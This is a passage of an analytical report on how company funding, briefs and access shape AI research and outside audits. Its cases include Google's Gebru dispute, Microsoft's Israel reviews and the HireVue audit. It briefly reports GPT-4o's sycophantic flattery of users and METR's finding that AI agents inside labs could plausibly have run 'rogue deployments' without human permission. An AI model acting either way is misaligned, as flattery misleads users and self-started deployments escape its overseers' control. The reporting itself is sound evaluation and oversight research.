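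Other explanations are less innocent but still don't involve falsified data. A company can test its drug against a weak alternative, which makes the drug look better even in an honest trial, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. The 2012 review found that company-funded trials were no worse on standard measures of quality. One possible explanation for their better results was that their authors drew conclusions the data did not justify. That should worry anyone who commissions an ethics review, because an ethics review depends on interpretation much more than a drug trial does.

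The size of the effect varies by field, so there is no single figure to borrow for AI. Of 11 studies of industry sponsorship in surgery, 5 found a significant link with positive results and 6 did not, although most had chosen their samples rather arbitrarily. By contrast, *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) cites an analysis of nutrition research in which studies funded entirely by industry were about seven times as likely to reach favourable as unfavourable conclusions.

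### How much AI research has company ties?

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, the best-known early statement of this worry about AI, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compare large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They argue that research money can make a company look socially responsible, give it a say in the events and decisions of the universities it funds, steer the questions scientists ask, and help it find academics who are receptive to its views. They want universities to debate what conditions to attach to the money. The tobacco comparison is a good guide to how a company could distort research, but not to how often AI companies do.

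Later studies have measured how common company ties are. Bosten and Kleinberg examined 58,687 papers published between 2000 and 2024 on natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. About 28% had at least one author with a company affiliation, and the share in 2024 was more than a third. It was highest at EMNLP, one of the field's top conferences, at 35%, and lowest at workshops, at 18%. Fewer than 3% of the papers had only company authors, so most papers with a company-affiliated author were collaborations with universities.

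These figures are a rough guide to influence at best. Bosten and Kleinberg treat any company affiliation as a conflict of interest, even if the employer has no stake in the result, and they did not look at whether the findings differed. The figures also miss professors who work only for a university but whose research a company pays for. Readers can't easily fill this gap, because the association that runs these conferences does not require authors to declare conflicts of interest. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest adding a checkbox to the submission form, which would take almost no effort.

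We know more about disclosure in social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of the papers in top journals had disclosable ties to industry, such as earlier funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of those papers did not mention them. Reviewers and journal editors often had undisclosed ties too. A fairly small group of scientists with long-standing relationships accounted for the pattern, and their work got more attention from other academics, policymakers and the press. Papers with industry ties were also less likely to focus on the effects of platform-wide features. None of the other studies comes as close to showing a difference in content, but this difference is in topics rather than conclusions, and the study covers social media rather than AI in general.

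In a smaller case, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined an article that called for AI policy to rest on scientific evidence, and found that 5 of its 17 authors had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies. People in the field would have recognized most of the names and known about these jobs, but a legislator's assistant might not have.

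### Selection without bribery

A company can also change what a field concludes without changing any researcher's mind. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds researchers whose views already suit it, without interfering in their work. Suppose ten researchers each publish two papers a year, and five tend to find that a product is harmful while the other five tend to find that it isn't. If a company's funding lets the second five publish four papers each, the yearly total becomes 10 papers that find harm and 20 that don't, raising the share of reassuring papers from 50% to 67%.

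In this example, a comparison of funded with unfunded papers would show a large funding effect, even though every researcher would have reached the same conclusions without the money. The Gujarat study could rule this out because the same auditors worked under both systems. Nobody has done the equivalent for AI ethicists, which makes it hard to settle Ochigame's charge that company money steered the whole field of AI ethics. The mechanism may not matter much to the public, since the literature ends up skewed either way. It does matter for the remedy, because rules that protect a reviewer from pressure won't help if the company picked her for views she already held.

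Bak-Coleman and colleagues also give an example of how study design can bias a result. In one paper, Meta's researchers treated a benefit to users' well-being as statistically significant at *p* < 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce an effect at least that large less than 10% of the time. A later collaboration between Meta and outside academics on the 2020 US election found that votes for Trump were 2.6% lower among people who had left the platform, with a *p*-value of 0.015. Correcting for the number of outcomes tested raised the *p*-value to 0.076. The researchers reported no significant effect, although the result would have met the threshold used in the well-being paper.

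The criticism is only partly fair. Researchers who test many outcomes should correct for the number of tests, so the election study may have been the more careful of the two. But the example does show that an honest analysis can still be far from neutral, and the looser standard happened to be applied to the good news.

None of these studies compares the conclusions of company-funded and independent AI research on the same question, as the Cochrane reviews do for drugs. Drug trials tend to measure similar things in similar ways and to declare their funding, but papers on AI ethics often do neither, so the comparison would be difficult. For now, we know that company ties are common and often undisclosed, and we have good reasons from other fields to expect a funding effect, but we don't know how large it is in AI research.

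### Google and "Stochastic Parrots"

Companies have more control over researchers they employ than over professors they fund. The best-known dispute over this control began in late 2020 at Google, where Timnit Gebru co-led a team on the ethics of AI. She and colleagues inside and outside the company wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which warned that ever-larger language models use a lot of energy, absorb the prejudices in their training text and produce fluent writing without understanding it. Google's managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the employees' names from it. She objected, and within days she no longer worked at Google.

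Gebru said that Google fired her. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept her account and cite the case as evidence that technology companies punish employees who raise concerns. They write that she refused to retract published work, which isn't quite right, because the paper did not come out until 2021.

Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, gave the company's account in a public message. He wrote that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks, and that the paper omitted recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said that Gebru had set conditions for staying, and that Google would not meet them and so had accepted her resignation. Gebru replied that she had offered to discuss a leaving date and that Google had ended her employment immediately instead.

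Google and Timnit Gebru disagree about whether she resigned, but in both accounts Google's managers decided whether a paper critical of a technology Google was developing could carry its employees' names. Dean's complaints about missing references may have been sound, but conference referees are supposed to catch such problems, and they accepted the paper. The findings reached the public, and Gebru lost her job. Google and other companies went on to build larger language models.

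### OpenAI's economists

A similar dispute at OpenAI in 2025 was over research on how AI will affect jobs and the economy. Four anonymous people told *Wired* that the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's possible economic harms, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team. One was the economist Tom Cunningham, who left in September. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* quotes his farewell message, in which he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company.

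OpenAI denied that it had pulled back and said it had only expanded the team's scope, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Landymore's *Closed Book* portrays the company as hiding inconvenient truths, but it and the other outlets' coverage all rely on the *Wired* report, so together they are only one piece of evidence.

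Cunningham's complaint is decent evidence that some staff felt pressure. He put his name to it, and people don't usually leave well-paid jobs over nothing. It's weaker evidence that OpenAI suppressed particular results, since the public accounts don't identify a finished paper that the company blocked. A list of the studies the team proposed and what became of each would settle most of the question, but only OpenAI could publish it.

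### When companies publish bad news

Despite the pattern described so far, companies sometimes publish unflattering accounts of their own products. In May 2025, OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, about an update that had made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, too eager to flatter and agree with users. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway, because the users who tried it seemed to like it, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI admitted that releasing it had been the wrong call and that it had no deployment evaluations that tracked sycophancy. Users had already noticed the flattery, but they would not have known about the testers' concerns if OpenAI had not disclosed them.

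One candid report doesn't show how many others were never published, however. Bak-Coleman and colleagues make this point about Facebook, which published a study of a measure that appeared to reduce hate speech. They know of nothing the company has published about a measure that failed, although it had surely tried some that did. They also cite four Meta employees who alleged that the company had deleted evidence of risks to children from its virtual-reality products. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

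Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that companies are freer to admit faults they can fix or whose cost they can survive, and have more reason to hide harms that have no profitable remedy, as asbestos manufacturers did. This could explain OpenAI's two cases. A chatbot that flatters its users is embarrassing, but OpenAI could withdraw the update, and admitting the problem may even have improved its reputation for honesty. OpenAI has no similar fix if its products put many people out of work. This is only a plausible guess based on two cases, but others could test it by sorting a company's publications by whether the problems they report are fixable.

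A second argument for company-backed research is that outsiders often can't do the work at all. Brundage and colleagues report that outside evaluators usually get a few weeks with a new model, sometimes only days, and have a fraction of the developer's staff and computing power. They rarely, if ever, see training data or detailed documentation. An evaluator who refuses all cooperation with the company stays independent but may get too little access to evaluate much.

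A review can produce uncomfortable findings even when the companies under review cooperate. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a small non-profit, access to their most capable internal models. They also shared the models' raw chains of thought, which are the working notes a model writes before it answers, and private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but not ones that would be hard to shut down. No outsider could have reached that conclusion from public documents, and the companies had no right to veto the report.

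### How evaluators limit company money

METR gets most of its money from donations. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its rules seem to have tightened, since its founder wrote earlier in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR still uses a significant amount of free model access from the companies.

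Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, thinks evaluators should be paid like any other profession and generally charges its clients the market rate. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo won't accept payment that depends on the outcome, or separate grants and investments from organizations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't work on its evaluation.

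Neither arrangement comes close to what the Gujarat auditors had.

| | Who picks the reviewer | Who pays | Who re-checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Hardly anyone |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings |
| METR | METR and the company, by agreement | Donors, with free model access from companies | No routine system |
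| Apollo Research | The client | The client | No routine system |

Apollo's rule against outcome-based pay removes the most obvious incentive to favor the client, but a client who dislikes a result can still hire another reviewer next time, much as a drug sponsor can take a study to another commercial review board. METR has dealt with the payment problem but still depends on access to models. Brundage and colleagues, who include staff at both organizations, write that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lead to them losing access to future models.

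METR has been unusually open about this. In its notes on the risk report, it writes that it depends on good working relationships with companies and that this affected the project. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information. Companies could also redact that information, and METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions. It has also criticized a company that gives it access, finding in November 2026 that an Anthropic risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

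METR deserves credit for those admissions, which also show that refusing a company's money does not make an evaluator independent of the company. The most serious weakness is that a company could withdraw silently. If one of five companies had withdrawn because its results were bad, readers would have seen a report on the other four without knowing that a fifth had taken part.

Several proposals would change who pays the reviewer. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, funds run by regulators, levies on the industry and payments from large customers. They like the idea of insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk, but they don't recommend any one model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier AI companies pay into a common assessment fund, which the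 Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help start.

A common fund would copy Gujarat's central pool and be a real improvement on separate contracts. By itself, it would not assign evaluators to companies, require companies to give them access or pay anyone to repeat their tests. The new system in Gujarat cost about $1,300 per plant, including the pollution controls that the plants installed, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300. An AI evaluation would cost far more, but the companies concerned can afford it. It would be harder to reproduce the Gujarat regulator's power to require every plant to accept an auditor it had not chosen.

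## How do the question asked and the records opened shape the answer?

An honest, well-paid reviewer can still write a reassuring report about a harmful system, because the organization under review usually chooses which question the reviewer answers and which records they see, and often what the public reads afterwards. For example, a supermarket chain might use face recognition cameras to spot known shoplifters, then hire an expert to review the system after customers complain.

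1. The chain asks how to run the cameras responsibly. Whether shops should have them at all is outside the brief, so the expert can't recommend removing them.
2. It limits the review to its ten newest stores, starting from a software update in March. Most of the complaints came from older stores before the update.
3. It chooses the measure. In the period under review, 100,000 people entered the stores and the cameras flagged 100 of them, 80 of whom were innocent. The brief asks for wrong flags as a share of all shoppers, which is 0.08%. As a share of flags, it is 80%.
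4. It gives the expert the policy manual and the camera logs, but not the complaints file, which contains customers' personal details.
5. Its press office writes the public summary, which announces that the cameras wrongly flag fewer than one shopper in 1,000.

Nobody has lied, and the expert did the job properly. Most of the choices can also be justified. For example, there is little point in testing software the chain no longer uses. London's Metropolitan Police and its outside reviewers had the same argument over denominators when assessing face recognition.

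### Microsoft's two reviews

Microsoft reviewed the same customer twice in 2025 and reached different conclusions, so its reviews are the best public case for comparing the briefs reviewers are given. The customer was Israel's Ministry of Defense, which buys storage and AI services, including translation, on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. In February, the Associated Press (AP) reported, citing internal Microsoft data, that the Israeli military's use of these products had risen sharply after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Employees raised concerns, and Microsoft investigated internally and hired an outside firm to gather more facts. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found "no evidence to date" that its Azure and AI technologies had been used to target or harm people in Gaza, and no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service.

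On 6 August the *Guardian* and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls. Nine days later, Microsoft announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff the interim result in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. The reviewers had found evidence supporting "elements" of the report, including information about the use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands by Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft had therefore disabled some services to a unit of the ministry.

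| | First review (May 2025) | Second review (August 2025 onwards) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Press reports and employees' concerns | The *Guardian*'s report of 6 August |
| Question | Did anyone use Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or break the terms of service? | Did a military unit use Azure to store phone calls from mass surveillance? |
| Reviewers | Microsoft and an outside law firm it did not name | Covington, with technical consultants |
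| Records | Interviews with dozens of employees, and documents | Financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, among other records |
| Result | No evidence of harm or of a breach | Evidence for parts of the report |
| Action | None announced | Some storage and AI services disabled |

The first question was nearly impossible to answer from the records Microsoft had. An invoice shows how much storage a customer bought, but not whether an officer used a stored phone call to choose a bombing target. Microsoft also acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

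"No evidence" of misuse is reassuring only if the search would probably have found misuse had there been any. Suppose an outsider thinks it 50% likely that a customer has misused a service. Let *d* be the chance that the company's records would reveal any misuse, and assume there are no false alarms. After a search that finds nothing, the outsider's estimate should fall to (1 − *d*) / (2 − *d*). That is 17% if *d* is 80%, but 47% if *d* is 10%, in which case the outsider has learned almost nothing. Nobody knows what *d* was for Microsoft's first review, but it was probably low for the question about harm.

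The wording of the question can't be the whole explanation, though. Microsoft's terms ban mass surveillance of civilians, so the first review's conclusion about the terms should have covered it. The AP had already reported that the military was using Azure to compile information from mass surveillance, including phone calls, according to the AP story *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products* in SecurityWeek. The *Guardian* added much more detail about the unit, the data and where it was stored. Microsoft credited the newspaper with "additional and precise allegations", and Smith thanked it for its reporting, which relied partly on sources with information that Microsoft could not access.

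The first review may also have suffered from its reliance on interviews. In *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB) says Microsoft cleared itself in May partly because "those who knew most told the least". Some of the company's engineers in Israel had served in Unit 8200 and appeared to understand what the data was for. The institute's claim is stronger than its evidence, because it also describes the concealment as only a possibility that executives had to face. But one of Microsoft's later reforms fits the theory that employees withheld information. The company is reviewing how it manages employees' security clearances in certain countries, and employees with clearances may know things that the law forbids them to tell head office.

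### The files nobody opened

Neither Microsoft nor Covington looked at what the ministry had stored. Smith explained that Microsoft protects its customers' privacy and does not open their content in this type of investigation. He added that this has business value because customers need to trust the service. Critics say this restriction left the main questions unanswered. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) points out that the investigators never established exactly what was on Azure or how the military used it.

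Microsoft's reason has some merit, because hospitals and newspapers also store files on Azure and would not want the company to read them whenever a journalist made an accusation. But in this case the privacy at stake was mostly that of the Palestinians on the recordings, and the rule protected the customer accused of recording them. Microsoft still found enough in its own records to act, so the rule limited its finding but did not prevent one. After deciding to disable the services, it invited the ministry to show that its use had complied with the terms. This seems a sensible way around the problem because it puts the burden of proof on the party that can open the files, but Microsoft has not published the ministry's answer.

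In June 2026 the company released Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, its public account of the completed review. It reports that Covington's factual findings "remain the same" as in September, and spends only a few sentences on them. The summary doesn't name the unit, list the disabled services or say how much data was involved. It never states outright that the ministry broke the terms of service. Most of the document describes Microsoft's human rights programme and five follow-up steps:

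- stricter checks before signing contracts related to national security
- the review of security clearances outside the United States
- periodic reviews of its acceptable-use and national security policies as circumstances change, including in conflict zones
- more guidance for employees on what customers may do with its products
- a channel called Trusted Technology Review, through which employees can report concerns, anonymously if they wish

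Covington suggested improvements at Microsoft's request. Microsoft says it is implementing them along with "other ideas we have developed", but it doesn't say which are which, so outsiders can't compare Covington's advice with Microsoft's response. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) contains little beyond the company's description of its plans.

The summary also omits changes at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. The Decoder, citing the Israeli newspaper *Globes*, reports that the subsidiary's general manager left in May 2026 after Microsoft's global leadership investigated its work with the ministry. Several managers responsible for governance reportedly left as well, and Microsoft France temporarily took over the subsidiary. *Globes* says the central concern was whether the subsidiary had been open with headquarters. If these reports are right,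 the inquiry had larger consequences inside the company than readers of the summary would guess.

The second review counts as "stopped" on the scale of uptake for the services Microsoft disabled. IHRB thinks this may be the first time since the start of the war in Gaza that a major US technology company has withdrawn any of its products from the Israeli military. The effect on the surveillance was probably small. An Israeli security official told the AP that the decision would do "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military, and the *Guardian*'s sources said that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft would not tell the AP how it would stop the military from using its other Azure subscriptions for the same purpose.

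Critics called the decision a good start. Hossam Nasr, one of more than a dozen employees whom Microsoft fired or police arrested after protests, told the AP that it was a "significant and unprecedented win" but covered only a few services to one unit. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) describes a letter that the organization and five partner groups sent to Microsoft the day after Smith's announcement. The groups questioned the scope of the review and asked the company to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities and suspend any service that contributed to abuses. Microsoft's follow-up steps change how it will handle future contracts and concerns, but the company does not promise the wider re-examination in the summary. In August 2026 the protest's organizers were still calling on Microsoft to cut its ties with the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year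 after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

### AnyVision

Microsoft had hired Covington for a similar job before. In June 2019 its venture capital arm, M12, joined a $74 million investment in AnyVision, an Israeli face recognition company. NBC News and other outlets then reported that AnyVision was helping to surveil Palestinians throughout the West Bank. PBS's *Microsoft divests from Israeli facial recognition startup* reports that Microsoft asked a Covington team under Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, to check whether AnyVision's work complied with Microsoft's principles against using face recognition for mass surveillance.

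The lawyers' answer, published in March 2020, was largely favourable to AnyVision. They confirmed that its technology was used at border crossing checkpoints. But according to M12's *Joint statement by Microsoft & AnyVision* (2020), the available evidence showed that the technology had never powered the alleged mass surveillance programme in the West Bank, and Covington "could not substantiate a breach" of AnyVision's pledge to its investor.

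This finding depends on what counts as mass surveillance. The lawyers confirmed that the army scanned the faces of Palestinians on their way into Israel, so the finding would not reassure someone who objects to that practice. The lawyers were asked to compare the company's conduct with Microsoft's principles, which did not rule out face recognition at a checkpoint.

Microsoft sold its stake anyway and stopped making minority investments in companies that sell face recognition. It explained that the audit had reinforced how little control a minority investor has over a company that sells sensitive technology. Bad publicity may have mattered more than the audit, but Microsoft did more than the finding required. A review that clears a system can still affect what the client does.

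The two Covington reviews are also weak evidence against the most cynical view of repeat business, that firms produce convenient findings so that clients will hire them again. Microsoft rehired Covington after a convenient finding, and the firm's second finding was less convenient. But the allegations were different, and by 2025 the *Guardian* had published so much detail that clearing Microsoft would have been hard to defend.

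### Choosing the product and the measure

HireVue, an American company, sells software that scores job applicants' recorded video interviews. In 2020 it hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm led by Cathy O'Neil, who wrote a well-known book on harmful algorithms. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only HireVue's ready-made tests, as used for graduates and others early in their careers. These tests rate people on eight qualities, such as communication and adaptability. ORCAA did not examine the custom tests that HireVue builds around a client's own measures of success, such as sales or performance reviews.

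ORCAA acknowledged these limits, writing that its review was "not a comprehensive audit" and that the use it examined was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. It had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging case because hard cases are more informative. In a press release, HireVue (2021) accurately quoted ORCAA's conclusion that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", but contradicted ORCAA by saying the audit covered "a representative use case".

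HireVue defended the phrase in The Markup's *Can auditing eliminate bias from algorithms* (2021), saying it had worked with ORCAA to choose a case with "substantial overlap" with the assessments that most of its candidates take. The overlap may well be real, since many clients could be using the same eight scores, but it doesn't justify leaving out the auditor's warning. Liz O'Sullivan, who co-founded a company that monitors AI for bias, told The Markup that turning ORCAA's thoughtful analysis into marketing was "undermining the legitimacy of the whole field".

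At first, readers had to sign a legal agreement before they could check the press release against the eight-page report, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) notes that by April 2022, more than a year after the news coverage of the announcement, anyone could download the full report from HireVue's website.

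The answer also depended on what the software was compared with. ORCAA checked whether it predicted the scores candidates would have received from trained human reviewers or in psychometric tests. It did not check whether people with high scores went on to do well in their jobs. If the human reviewers marked some accents down, software that copied them perfectly would still do well on this comparison. HireVue checked for bias separately, and was still studying accents when ORCAA wrote its report.

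The main measure of bias was the "four-fifths rule" from US employment guidelines. It compares the pass rates of different groups and treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. In ORCAA's example, 75% of men and 70% of women pass, and the ratio is 0.70 / 0.75, or 0.93. But the result depends on whom the auditor counts. HireVue had found suggestive evidence that some groups were more likely to abandon an assessment after starting it, and someone who gives up has no score. This can change the result, as another invented example shows:

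| | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started the assessment | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Finished it | 900 | 700 | |
| Passed | 450 | 350 | |
| Pass rate among those who finished | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Pass rate among those who started | 45% | 35% | 0.78 |

The assessment looks perfectly fair by one count but falls below the threshold by the other. Neither count is clearly right, because people abandon job applications for many reasons. ORCAA raised the issue, and HireVue planned to survey job seekers about it.

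One change made after the audit has a similar problem. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a human to score because they contained too little speech or were inaudible. Minority candidates more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know", so the software set aside more of their videos. After confirming that its training data contained enough short answers, HireVue let the algorithm score them. This closed the gap between the groups but reduced human review, and ORCAA didn't report whether it helped minority candidates get jobs.

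The audit probably led to some improvements. ORCAA's report lists 20 steps to address the concerns. HireVue had taken or begun 6 of them before the audit, including removing facial analysis, and had completed 4 since. The remaining 10 were in progress or planned. ORCAA relied on HireVue's account of this progress without checking it.

Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* is harsher, noting that ORCAA worked from documents, without analysing HireVue's data or testing its models, and did not cover the types of model most likely to be biased. Brookings suggests that under proper standards the work might count as a case study rather than an audit. That seems a fair description of the method, and ORCAA itself calls the process an "extended conversation". The harm came mostly from publicly presenting a limited exercise as a general one.

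### Choosing the period and the legal test

The Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, worked with Google's AI company DeepMind on Streams, an app that alerts doctors when test results suggest acute kidney injury. The app used a simple decision tree rather than AI. From late 2015 onwards, the hospitals gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test it. In 2017 the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, found that the hospitals had not properly informed patients. Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law* explains that the regulator also rejected the argument that testing the app was part of patients' "direct care" and so had their implied consent.

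The Royal Free promised the regulator that it would commission an outside audit, and it chose the law firm Linklaters. DeepMind Health had its own panel of outside reviewers, but the hospitals were responsible for this audit. In June 2018 the Royal Free published the audit's finding that its use of Streams was lawful, with some room for improvement.

The patient-privacy group medConfidential objected that the lawyers had excluded any "historical review of issues arising prior to the date of our appointment". The events that caused the scandal took place in that excluded period. According to medConfidential, the audit explicitly did not explain why the hospitals had needed 1.6 million records.

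The defence is that the regulator had set this scope. King (2018), in *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams*, writes for DeepMind that the promise was to audit the Royal Free's "current data processing arrangements". The regulator had already ruled on the earlier period, so a second ruling by the hospitals' paid lawyers would have had little value. This is a good answer to the charge that the hospitals chose a convenient starting date to hide the past. It is less convincing about the number of records, which was a current question because medConfidential said DeepMind still held data on more than a million past patients.

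Fiona Caldicott, who as National Data Guardian advised the English health service on confidentiality, had a more basic objection, which was that Linklaters had used the wrong test (National Data Guardian, 2018). The lawyers asked whether sharing the data would trouble the conscience of a reasonable health professional, but she thought they should have asked what patients would reasonably expect. In her view, the audit relied too heavily on a case from 2000 that concerned anonymized data and came before Britain's Human Rights Act took effect. Later judgments, she wrote, favoured the patient's point of view.

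The choice of test matters a great deal, because a doctor who believes an app will save lives may have a clear conscience about sharing records with its developer, while a patient who once visited for a broken wrist may be astonished to learn that a Google company has the file. Linklaters also treated testing as part of direct care, a position the regulator had rejected the year before. Caldicott said she had no power to rule on the law, so her letter did not overturn the audit. In July 2019 the regulator said it had "no further outstanding concerns regarding the current processing" of data in Streams.

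### The case for narrow briefs

Broad briefs can cause problems too, although critics of these reviews usually want broader ones. A question such as whether a company's technology harms people gives reviewers no clear point at which to stop, and they can answer it with a vague statement or with "no evidence". Microsoft's first review addressed nearly that question and led to no announced change. The second concerned one unit and one kind of data, and Microsoft disabled services 50 days after the *Guardian*'s report. The genome project's ethics advisers had similar trouble with a broad brief.

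Narrow briefs also tend to produce practical advice. Linklaters recommended that the Royal Free end an old memorandum of understanding about its wider plans with DeepMind, and DeepMind agreed to help end it. HireVue rewrote its instructions so that candidates could tell whether an algorithm was scoring them. These changes are modest, but an outsider could check whether they happened. Reviewers with a narrow brief can also decline to judge what they don't understand, as ORCAA did with cybersecurity.

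A narrow brief is much less worrying if the organization doesn't get to choose what falls inside it. Brookings compares the HireVue audit with Northeastern University researchers' audit of Pymetrics, which also sells hiring software. The researchers mainly asked whether the company's process met a legal standard for non-discrimination, which is also a narrow question. But they examined seven models, some of which they picked at random from recent clients, and did not tell Pymetrics in advance what they would do. They had access to data and source code, received their funding as a grant before the results came in, and kept the right to publish. They still did not release bias statistics for the finished models, so the public learned less than they did.

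Something similar happened by accident in Microsoft's second review, where journalists and their sources had in effect picked the unit and the data to investigate. An organization could do this deliberately by letting employees or the people affected by a system choose some of the questions. Microsoft's new reporting channel partly does this, since any employee can raise a concern there, but the company's Trusted Technology group decides where to send it.

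## What became of the ethics advice the Pentagon commissioned?

The US Department of Defense has paid for advice on the ethics of military robots and AI since at least 2006. Most of the advice concerned how to use these systems responsibly, and little of it addressed whether to use them at all. Two research projects from the 2000s had no clear influence on the department's rules on autonomous weapons. A later set of five principles became official policy within four months, but the department's AI strategy of January 2026 does not mention them.

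### Software to restrain a robot

In 2006 the Army Research Office gave a grant to Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) describes the project's two tasks as surveying opinion on robots that kill and building an "artificial conscience" to hold such a robot to the laws of war.

Arkin thought that robots might eventually behave better than soldiers, who sometimes commit atrocities out of fear, anger or revenge. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure of a target. In slides for a defence industry audience, Arkin (2014), in *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems*, explains how the software would decide whether to fire:

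1. The laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's orders on when it may shoot, determine which lethal actions are forbidden.
2. The rules of engagement and the mission determine which lethal actions are obligatory.
3. The robot fires only if the action is obligatory and not forbidden. It is not enough for the action to be permissible.

For example, a robot guarding a bridge might spot an enemy truck several miles away. The law might let a soldier destroy the truck, but the robot would hold its fire if its mission covered only the bridge.

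A component called the "ethical governor" sits between the robot's planning software and its weapons and blocks or alters any lethal action that breaks these rules. Arkin's team also built an adviser that shows operators, before a mission, what they will be responsible for, and a model of guilt that makes the robot less likely to repeat a wrongful act.

The team tested the governor on a simulated drone. The governor applies the rules to whatever the robot's sensors report, so it may approve an unlawful shot if the sensors misidentify a farmer's shovel as a rifle. Arkin's 2014 list of open research questions still included how to tell combatants from civilians and how to recognize that an enemy has surrendered or been wounded.

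He was candid about these limits. In the conclusion of his 2007 technical report, he called the work "very preliminary and subject to major revision" (reproduced in Schneier (2008), *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*). He also told the U.S. Army's news service that such robots should have only narrow uses, such as clearing rooms or guarding a perimeter, and said, "We should not create robot armies even if it were possible" (*Seeking the ethical robot*).

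### What the survey found

In *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, Moshkina and Arkin analysed 430 usable responses to an online survey that closed in October 2007. Respondents' support fell as the machine gained control from the human.

| | Acceptable in military roles | Acceptable for taking human life |
|---|---|---|
| Human soldier | 85% | 68% |
| Robot under a soldier's control | 73% | 56% |
| Autonomous robot | 51% | 33% |

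These figures are averages over several roles, such as sentry duty and crowd control, and several situations, such as open warfare and covert operations. Fifty-six percent of respondents opposed letting an autonomous robot take human life, and 69 percent thought using robots would make wars easier to start.

The sample was far from representative. Most respondents had to ask for a link to the survey, 54% had worked in robotics research, and only 11% were women. Another 87 people started the survey but gave incomplete answers. The largest group stopped at the questions about where soldiers and robots should fight, and Moshkina and Arkin suspected the subject made them uncomfortable. If all 87 had opposed letting autonomous robots kill, the share opposed would have risen from 56% to about 63%.

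The project's title already assumed that battlefield robots would be deployed, and one of the project's stated aims was to "understand, define, and shape expectations" about them. Arkin told the Army that the results would help it determine the "most effective and appropriate usage" of robotic weapons. The researchers asked whether such weapons were acceptable and published the unwelcome answer. But under the brief, public opposition would inform how the Army used the weapons, not whether it should abandon them.

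The advice reached people close to the decisions. Arkin spoke at a workshop on autonomy run by the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 2007, and to an Army Science Board study of armed ground robots in 2009. Yet in his 2014 slides he listed the military's reasons for buying robots as needing fewer soldiers, fighting over larger areas, striking further and losing fewer of its own troops. He wrote that reducing ethical violations did "not yet appear anywhere". This is good evidence that his sponsors had made little use of his idea, because he had a strong reason to report it if they had.

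### The Navy's ethics report

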